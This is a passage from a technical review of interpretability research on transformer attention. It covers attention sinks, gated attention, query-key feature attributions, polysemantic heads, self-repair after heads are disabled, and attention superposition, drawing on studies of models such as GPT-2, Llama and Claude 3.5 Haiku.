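Long texts pose a further difficulty, because different sets of weights can give the same output. Suppose three positions have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give an output of (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that if values have 64 entries and a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights usually give exactly the same output, because there are more weights than the output can determine. They proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the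 output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on separators.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention as an explanation. They compute "efficient attention", which isolates the effective part of the attention weights, and report that it has a causal role in the model's output on tasks that need context. Their defence applies to this corrected version, not to the raw weights usually shown in pictures.

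### A position holds more than its word

The lines in an attention picture connect words, but a head operates on vectors that, after the first layer, also contain information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each vector still comes from the token at its position by measuring how sensitive the vector is to each input token. In BERT, that token's median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

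In the last layer, however, a linear map trained to identify a vector's original token could still pick it out from the others in the sentence 93% of the time. So a line to "Smith" leads to a vector that usually identifies "Smith", but the vector also contains much other information that the head may be reading instead.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to correct for the mixing by combining the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each original token reaches a position. Their two methods matched the effect of removing a token more closely than raw weights did. But both still start from attention weights, so, like raw weights, they can overstate a token's contribution when a large weight falls on a short vector.

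The odd-one-out head that Luger and colleagues examined is an extreme case. At "Ivory" in the text about a trip to Zambia, it put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the word "a" explains this. The largest term in the head's score paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with one of the Zambian features that an earlier head had put at "a".

The weight fell to 0.08 when the text named Zambia instead of Ivory Coast, and to 0.10 when it named Lusaka, Zambia's capital. The replacement comes after "a" in the text, so it can't have changed the vector at "a", only the query and the keys after "a". Someone who saw only the weights would probably have dismissed the line as noise.

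### Attention sinks

Large attention weights in language models most often fall on tokens that are hardly relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across this while trying to run models on endless text with a fixed-size KV cache. Keeping only the entries for the most recent tokens failed as soon as the first tokens of the text dropped out of the cache. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

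The content of those four tokens barely mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. What mattered was that they came first. In Llama-2-7B, the heads in every layer after the first two attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. Four model families depended on them, to very different degrees:

| Perplexity, by number of initial tokens kept | None | One | Four |
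|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

The softmax accounts for the collapse. If the first token has 90% of a head's weight and its entry is deleted, each remaining weight becomes ten times as large. A head that had been writing almost nothing now writes a strong blend of whatever is left. Experiments that delete cache entries to test a model's memory can therefore mislead, because the model can fail badly without having lost any information it needed.

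Xiao and colleagues explain sinks as a way for a head to do nothing. A head's weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the head puts the spare weight where it does little harm. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. Kobayashi and colleagues' results for separators in BERT fit this explanation well.

Another explanation is that sinks limit mixing. Each layer blends information from other positions into every vector, and after dozens of layers the vectors could become too alike to be useful. Putting attention weight on a sink reduces how much a head blends in from the other tokens. The two explanations are compatible, since doing nothing in many heads is one way to limit mixing. But if mixing is the main problem, sinks should be stronger in deeper models and on longer texts, even when there are relevant tokens to attend to.

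If heads only need a way to do nothing, giving them one should make sinks unnecessary. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a model with 160 million parameters by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

weight(i, j) = e^score(i, j) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^score over positions 1 to i)

When all the scores are very negative, all the weights are now close to zero. Yet this model still scored 19.90 with one initial token in its cache and 18.01 with four, where lower is better. A model trained with a special sink token at the start of every text needed only that token. These results count somewhat against the simplest version of the explanation, though the model was small and was tested on a single sample of text.

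A different change worked much better. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head, between the weighted sum of the values and the output matrix:

gated sum = (weighted sum of values) × sigmoid(W_gate x_i)

The sigmoid turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The gate depends on the vector at position i, where the head writes, so it can shut off the head's output there whatever the attention weights are.

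Without gates, the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention across layers, and 83% in one layer. With gates, it received 4.8% on average and 4% in that layer. Gates also lowered the perplexity of a model with 15 billion parameters from 6.03 to 5.76, while using the same number of extra parameters for more heads lowered it only to 5.95. Training became more stable, and scores on a set of long-text tests rose by more than 10 points when the texts were longer than those in training.

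So a good language model doesn't need sinks. The result supports the idea that heads use sinks to write nothing, because the sinks largely disappeared once the heads had another way to do that. It doesn't rule out the idea that sinks limit mixing, since a closed gate also stops information from moving. It also doesn't show that sinks held the ordinary models back. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the extra nonlinearity that the gate adds between the value and output matrices.

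Pictures of attention should be less cluttered in gated models, but they may not show what a head does any more accurately. A head could give "Smith" a weight of 0.9 and its gate could then multiply the result by 0.02, so the head would do almost nothing despite the large weight.

### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Correcting attention weights for size and mixing gives a better idea of what a head receives, but it doesn't explain why the head attends to a given position. Kamath and colleagues address this question with a method they call QK attributions.

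The method needs a list of features. They obtain one with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Suppose the vector at the reading position i contains features f_m with strengths a_m, and the vector at position j contains features f_n with strengths b_n. The score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, apart from a constant, so it can be multiplied out:

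score(i, j) = the sum over m and n of a_m × b_n × (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n) + leftover terms

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one from each position, except for a few leftover terms that come from a constant in the autoencoder and from the part of the vector it failed to capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised the score and which lowered it.

In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally, and a second sentence, about feeling sad, stops at the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the name with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier diagrams showed that information went from "Sally" to the output, but not why the model chose that token. The new method showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

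Other heads had earlier copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as in the usual account of induction. Their attention scores came mainly from pairing a feature for first names with a feature for titles that come before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and not just from "Aunt" being the previous token.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the 3–10% of heads that mattered most for the link from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". They removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally", but only in those heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change that many heads because others compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

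An attention score can come from several independent pairs of features, each with one feature at the position the head looks from and one at the position it looks to. If a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", a head looking from the second "Mary" to "Sue" can match two such pairs. One pairs "Mary" with "the token after 'Mary'", and the other pairs the aunt-name features at both positions. With invented numbers, the first pair might have strengths of 2 and 1.5 and the second 1 and 2. If W_QK gives each pair a factor of 1 and ignores every other combination, the score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5, with 3 from the first pair and 2 from the second.

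The model is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". A picture of attention would show a few heads attending to option B, but not why they do so. The attributions suggest that these heads don't work out the answer themselves, because the tokens of option B already carry a feature for a correct answer by the time the heads run. The heads generally tend to attend to that feature, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

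Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, and the changes in the model's answer supported their account. They couldn't fully trace how the feature arose because the autoencoders had missed parts of the vectors. So the attributions explain how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but leave much of the marking unexplained.

The main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the method explains a position's attention score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of the other positions. The method can compute attributions for every position, including negative terms, but someone still has to inspect them by hand to see why the other positions received less attention.

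Explaining single cases also doesn't yield a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 ("1" and "776"). The attributions for individual years were consistent with a rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when they tested the years in sequence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, and there was no sign of this limit in the attributions.

### Finding the features without a dictionary

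In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still begin by saying that "we lack tools" to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They know of QK attributions, but wanted a method that doesn't require training autoencoders first.

They start from a property that might matter, such as whether an item in a list belongs to the category that the prompt asks for. They collect many queries q, each with keys k from items that match and from items that don't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. The product q kᵀ is a table of every entry of the query times every entry of the key. Subtracting one average table from the other leaves the interaction due to the property:

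difference = average of q kᵀ for matching items − average of q kᵀ for other items

A standard decomposition then gives the directions in which the queries and keys represent the property. The number of these directions is the property's rank. In small attention heads trained on artificial data, the method recovered the correct rank as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep its features apart. In heads with too few dimensions, features shared dimensions and the method could not separate them properly.

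In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up a single dimension. Swapping the keys of two items in just these five dimensions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, for instance from a fruit to an animal. Some of the attention didn't move, so these heads must also use something else.

In another test, the prompt listed nine objects in nine boxes, and the model had to name the box that held one of them, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by its identity. Position took two or three dimensions, and identity took nine or ten. Changing both together moved most of the attention to another box.

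Lee and colleagues could then divide each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one prompt, the order part gave some support to the wrong box, an error that is easy to miss after the softmax. However, this method can only test properties that the researcher already suspects, whereas an autoencoder may turn up a feature that nobody expected, such as Zambia at the word "a".

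### Bringing the competition back in

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal directly with the competition between positions. They break W_QK into rank-one pieces, each pairing one direction at the reading position with one at the position being read. A candidate cause is what one earlier head or MLP layer wrote along one of these directions. Their method, ACC++, repeatedly removes the most influential candidate and recomputes the softmax over all positions, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then counts the removed candidates as the cause.

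For sentences like the one about Mary and John, ACC++ found an average of 154 causal links in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for an earlier version that approximated the softmax. The links also differed with the order of the names, so the same head may attend for different reasons in different sentence patterns.

Whether people can interpret the links is less certain. A language model wrote a short description of each link, and the link counted as interpretable if its description fitted new examples better than chance. This was true of 63% of the links in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

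The approach also assumes that the rank-one pieces correspond to features the model uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found this correspondence in a toy model with known features. They also proved that it holds for a head that responds to one pair of features when all the features are spread evenly in every direction. The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so there they could confirm only an indirect prediction, that a head's score on a pair of tokens should come from few of the pieces.

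### What a full explanation would include

A full explanation of the 0.87 attention weight from "Ivory" to "a" would list the pairs of features that produced nearly all of the score behind that weight. It would also show why the other positions scored lower, including the first token, which often receives the spare weight. Finally, it would trace the features at both positions back to the parts of the model that wrote them.

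An explanation would then have to trace the head's output, because an attention weight of 0.87 on a short vector may have no effect. It would have to identify what the head wrote at "Ivory", which later part of the model used it, and how the prediction changes without it. An experiment should change the supposed cause and keep the rest of the text the same.

Luger and colleagues found the leading pair of features and the earlier head that wrote the Zambian feature. But when other African countries replaced Ivory Coast, the weight was typically less than a third as large, and a mismatch with Zambia does not explain why.

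## Is a single head a unit with one job?

Even a full explanation of the attention weight from "Ivory" to "a" would cover only one head on one text. But names such as "induction head" and "retrieval head" suggest that a head does the same job wherever it is active, and that no other head does that job. Either assumption can fail without the other, since a head may do several jobs or share a job with other heads.

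### Tasks that depend on a few heads

In 2019, Voita and colleagues described specialised heads in translation models, and Michel and colleagues showed that individual heads can be removed from a trained transformer without losing much performance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies for the conclusion that many heads are redundant and a model needs only some of its heads to perform well.

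Bair and colleagues then looked for the heads that particular tasks depend on in newer models. They disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero in six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so testing them one by one is slow. Instead, the researchers disabled random sets of heads and fitted a formula in which each head raises or lowers the model's score by a fixed amount, favoring solutions in which few heads matter. This usually took 100 to 200 tests per task, compared with 5,120 for a step-by-step search.

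The table shows how many percentage points two of the models lost when the top five heads for a task were disabled. The general score is an average over four common language tests.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, task | Llama 3.1 8B, general | Qwen 2.5 7B, task | Qwen 2.5 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 40.6 | 1.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Short programs | 11.7 | 0.7 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Swearing | 80.0 | 0.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
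| Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 | 27.7 | 3.6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads account for most of the loss in math, and disabling only those two lowered the score by 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic had independently identified the same two heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

Bair and colleagues also report that larger models concentrate tasks in fewer heads, but their results are mixed. Removing five heads lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's math score by 23 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 60.

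Heads that look redundant can also have different jobs. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one mostly responds to longer matches. In random sequences, this head put less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction would predict when only one token had repeated, and over 0.7 when two or more had. The other head already reached 0.7 after one repeated token. In ordinary text, replacing the earlier of two matching tokens cut the first head's attention from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43.

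These results show that a task can depend heavily on a few heads, but not that those heads do the task on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads for a task and disabled most of the others, the model performed poorly. They also set aside what they call universal heads, which many tasks need and which are mostly in the first two layers. Disabling one such head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on math, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests, and the model began to repeat itself.

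The results also don't show that a head has only one job. A head that matters for math but not for four general tests could still do other things that none of those tests measures. In the two smallest Llama models, the same one or two heads mattered for questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Disabling one of them lowered scores on those questions, and on a broad knowledge test with a similar format, to about the 25% expected from guessing, but barely changed scores on the other general tests. Someone who had tested only the biology questions might have concluded that the head was specific to biology.

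### Heads that do several things

The clearest example of a head with several jobs comes from the line-breaking study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the heads that work out the width of a line attends from each newline to an earlier newline. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also links the two tokens of a year and attends between the pieces of a long word, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

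Luger and colleagues tested whether the head treats all three cases alike, for example as a second piece attending to a first. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most, and plotted them along the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, and most of the examples they looked at fitted one of the three. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, and they found the head without much searching.

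Kissane and colleagues tried to estimate how common such heads are by examining all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, using the weighted sums of values from its 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature it learns is a direction with 768 entries, which one can cut into 12 slices of 64, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

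share of head k = length of slice k ÷ total length of all 12 slices

If a feature's slices have length 3 for one head, 1 for another and 0 for the rest, the first head's share of that feature is 75%. For each head, one of the researchers inspected the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

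They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. They wrote test texts for each behaviour and disabled the layer's heads one at a time. Disabling head 2 did the most damage on both sets. Head 7 in the same layer is the copy-suppression head, which according to McDougall and colleagues has one main role across all of the training text. So heads in the same layer can differ a great deal in how many jobs they do.

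The 90% figure depends on what counts as a different job, which is hard to decide for a second head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues had found that this head selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues examined it on ordinary text, none of the examples where it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Those examples included judgements of whether a text is positive or negative and a dialogue between two speakers.

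In each case, the head's OV circuit copied what was at the attended position. Its QK circuit matched a feature for content the model had marked as relevant with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The features differed completely from case to case, and their directions in the residual stream were almost unrelated, but the head's key matrix turned them into similar keys. When Luger and colleagues ran the same test on the year features of the line-width head, the features with the most similar keys were all about years.

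Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one very general job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to test on the rest.

Someone who listed this head's ten main features might find ones for multiple choice, sentiment and dialogue, and count the head as polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues' method could therefore overstate the number of heads with several jobs. It could also understate that number, since the top ten features may not include a head's rarer uses. The exact percentage deserves little weight, but the experiment on head 2 doesn't depend on it.

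### When other parts make up for a missing head

Much of the evidence about what heads do comes from disabling them. This method works best when the rest of the model behaves as before, but disabling a head often changes how other parts behave.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts about facts in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at the last position with its output from an unrelated prompt. In some cases, a later attention layer then raised the score of the model's original answer more than it normally would. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

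Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with the depth of the removed layer, and they accounted for almost all of it when that layer was the 23rd of 32.

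Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They first measured a head's direct effect, how much its output directly adds to the score of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with one from unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

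For many heads in the later layers, the model compensated when the head was removed, but this self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads, the size of the head's direct effect barely predicted the effect of removing it.

Some of the repair happens because a transformer divides the vector by a measure of its length before computing the final scores. Heads often push in the same direction as the rest of the model, so removing one shortens the vector, and the division then shrinks everything else less. Suppose the correct token has a score of 12, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head increases the rest of the score by 2%. The new score is 11.5 × 1.02 = 11.73, so the loss is 0.27 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for about 30% of a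 head's direct effect.

Neurons also make up for some of the effect lost when a head is removed. For one head in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the head was removed. The neurons that helped varied from prompt to prompt.

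So most of the known ways a model compensates don't involve another head taking over the job. The best example of heads that do take over is the group of backup heads that replace the name-mover heads in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda point out that these backup heads move names on other text anyway. They suggest that several heads can do this job, and that the first one to do it may leave a signal that the job is done. They acknowledge evidence against this as a general explanation. For example, in their experience, previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

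If disabling a head has little effect, the head may have been idle, or other parts of the model may have compensated through self-repair. Pruning results like those of Michel and colleagues therefore show that a model can do without certain heads, but not that those heads were doing nothing.

A large effect is easier to interpret, because it appears despite any compensation. But it can also be an artefact of setting a head's output to exactly zero, which never happens in training. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeroing for that reason. Bair and colleagues did zero their heads, but general scores barely changed, which suggests that zeroing didn't damage the models broadly, at least for the heads in the table.

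Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable when tracing which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the others, so a partly repaired head still stands out. But heads near the cutoff may be misclassified.

### One behaviour in several heads

A behaviour could also belong to several heads in such a way that no one head shows it fully. Researchers call this attention superposition. Suppose three heads divide their attention as follows:

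| | Previous token | Last name | Last comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 + head 2 − head 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a layer has three heads that each split their attention equally between two tokens. Head 1 attends to the last name and the previous token, head 2 to the last name and the last comma, and head 3 to the previous token and the last comma. If heads 1 and 2 write a piece of information in one direction and head 3 writes it in the opposite direction, the contributions from the previous token and the comma cancel, and the total contains that information only from the last name. Other combinations isolate the previous token or the last comma. The layer can therefore perform three separate behaviours, even though each head examined alone appears to mix two of them.

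Researchers at Anthropic tested for this in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained what they call multitoken transcoders to imitate single layers of an 18-layer transformer. A multitoken transcoder has 100,000 features. Each one detects something at an earlier position, moves it, and writes a fixed vector at a later position. To move it, the feature uses its own mix of the attention weights of the layer's real heads:

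weight of the feature from i to j = the sum over heads h of c_h × weight_h(i, j)

The numbers c_h are learned in training and may be negative. In the example above, the feature for the last name would have the values 1, 1 and −1.

They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret because they more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

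The unrestricted version can always set all but one of the c_h to zero, so it should do at least as well whether or not the model has attention superposition. Only the size of the difference is informative, and nobody knows how large it would be in a model whose heads each had one job. Several heads that each do the same job could also produce a difference. Jermyn and colleagues found groups of features that relied on the same mix of known induction heads, and each of those heads may well perform induction by itself. They describe the result as a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, and ask readers to treat all of this work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

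They also found signs that behaviours span multiple layers. A single sparse autoencoder trained on the values from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Both layers have clear induction heads, so some of the reduction may come from heads in different layers reading the same information.

### Splitting the weights instead of the heads

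Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, approached the question from the weights. They studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. Their method, which they call parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces of rank one. For the matrix that computes the queries of all the heads in a layer,

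W_Q = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

Here v_1 is the direction that the first piece reads from the residual stream, and u_1 is what it adds to the queries, with one slice for each head. A piece can therefore belong to a single head or to all of them. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any given text. The model must also still work when the method removes any combination of the unneeded pieces, including combinations chosen to harm its performance the most.

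In the model's second attention layer, most of the query and key pieces had weights in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads compute something jointly, because weights can be present without doing anything important. They therefore examined particular behaviours.

The layer has a typical previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads attend there too, though less. One query piece and one key piece, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, together raise the scores of recent positions in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. The researchers saw the same effect on the prompts they examined when they removed only this pair's contribution to the scores. Removing any other query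 piece made no visible difference.

That is good evidence that several heads depend on the same piece, but it is less clear that they jointly carry out one behaviour. The query piece has a slice in each head, so removing it changes all of them at once. If each head had learned separately to attend to recent tokens, but all used the same direction in the stream, the method would probably still combine them into one piece and the experiment would give similar results. Removing one slice at a time would be more informative.

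Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads read largely different information from the recent tokens and mostly write it in different directions. They suggest that several heads together may move more of the previous token's vector than one head could. If so, the heads share a rule for which tokens to attend to, but each moves its own part of the content.

The same query piece also helps several heads, including the previous-token head, attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks, each at a different range. The previous-token head therefore has at least two behaviours and shares both with other heads. Other pieces are more concentrated. The query piece that detects phrases such as "there is" and "it seems" is mainly in one head, with a smaller part in a second and almost nothing elsewhere.

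These results are only as reliable as the pieces. The model failed badly when the researchers searched harder for damaging combinations of pieces than they had in training, so some pieces that the method counts as unneeded on a text must still matter there.

The number of heads a task uses also depends on training. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models to use as few links between positions as possible while keeping their prediction error close to its original level. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible links, and a 7-billion-parameter model used 0.44%. They then looked for the smallest set of heads that explained 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task. This set was up to four times smaller after the extra training. Ordinary models therefore seem to use more heads than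 necessary for some tasks. However, the extra training may have given the remaining heads new jobs.

### Whether the findings conflict

Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the multitoken transcoders, wrote in May 2026 that they suspect attention superposition exists but have no confirmed example in a real large language model. The three groups use different standards, which may be why this seems to contradict both earlier results.

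Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to make out in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. Even the heads that count characters in a line don't qualify, because each is interpretable by itself. Previous-token behaviour doesn't qualify either, because one head displays it plainly. The multitoken transcoders provide statistical evidence that features do better when they can use several heads, but they haven't yielded a confirmed example of such a behaviour.

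Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have found attention superposition either. They reserve the term for a layer that spreads a set of computations over a smaller number of heads. The three heads in the table above wouldn't count, because they have only three behaviours.

All three findings can therefore be true. We don't yet know how common shared behaviours are. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the pieces in attention layers usually extend over several heads, whereas Bair and colleagues find that two heads account for most of what a much larger model loses in math. Model size might explain the difference, but so might the choice of behaviour. The previous token can help with nearly every prediction, so attending to it is useful in many heads, whereas finding the first number in a calculation is useful in only a few.

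### Why neurons have a better replacement

Neurons have the same two problems, and researchers have largely stopped treating them as the basic units of MLP layers. Instead, they use sparse features, such as transcoder units, only a few of which are active at a time. According to Luger and colleagues, transcoders imitate a layer imperfectly, but their units are often easier to interpret than neurons and have been useful for tracing computations through whole models.

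Even for neurons, such features are not definitive, because they depend on the transcoder's size. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders with room for 4,000 units and those with room for 32,000 both used nearly all of them, because broad features split into narrower ones. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces however many were available.

There are several partial substitutes for the single head as a unit of analysis. One is the set of features that Kissane and colleagues learned, which describe what a layer's heads write. About 80% of the GPT-2 features they sampled were interpretable. The features also helped to explain the position signal that Wang and colleagues had found in the sentences with Mary and John, suggesting that it records whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

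To test this, Kissane and colleagues took the two layers that contain induction heads and replaced their output at the second "John" with output from other sentences. These sentences had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against setting the output to zero. When the other sentences differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", it retained 43%. This would have been hard to see from the heads alone, because their attention follows the usual induction pattern in both cases.

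But features of the output don't explain why a head attends where it does. Multitoken transcoders describe where information comes from as well as what it is, but they reuse the original heads' attention weights. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention weights from matching pairs of rank-one features, about a thousand induction features contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, which didn't match the original weights well enough. They also tried to replace a layer with a much larger number of simple heads. Some of these learned recognisable jobs, but training them well proved too difficult.

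Rank is the main reason for the difficulty. Copying doesn't fit into rank-one units, because a head that can copy any word must be able to write in many directions. In a model with only two layers, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features that apply the same simple rule to different tokens, such as "'board' is next by induction".

The softmax also makes it hard to isolate the effect of one part of an attention score. A transcoder's units contribute to a layer's output by addition, so a researcher can remove one and see exactly what it contributed. The parts of an attention score also add up, but the softmax then converts the scores to weights, so removing one part changes the weight on every position by an amount that depends on the other parts.

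Parameter decomposition avoids some of this because it applies the same procedure to attention and MLP layers and keeps the model's own softmax. It may be the better approach, but the evidence so far comes from very small models.

### What would settle the matter

Luger and colleagues propose a direct test for heads with several jobs. Researchers would replace the line-width head with three heads, one each for years, split words and newlines, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. If no such replacement works, the three behaviours share more computation than the plots suggest. The same test on the answer-selection head should fail if that head has one general job.

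One convincing example of a behaviour shared across heads in a large model would change the debate. Researchers would have to predict where information moves from a combination of heads, show that no single head allows the same prediction, and remove the combined behaviour while leaving each head's main use intact. Luger and colleagues suggest looking for such behaviours in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active.

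The comparison by Jermyn and colleagues needs a baseline to show how common attention superposition is, which an example could not show. Researchers could build or train a small model in which each head is known to have one job, then measure how much worse the features become when each may use only one head. If the restricted features still require two to four times as many to be active, the original result is little evidence of attention superposition. If the difference nearly disappears, the original result is much stronger evidence.
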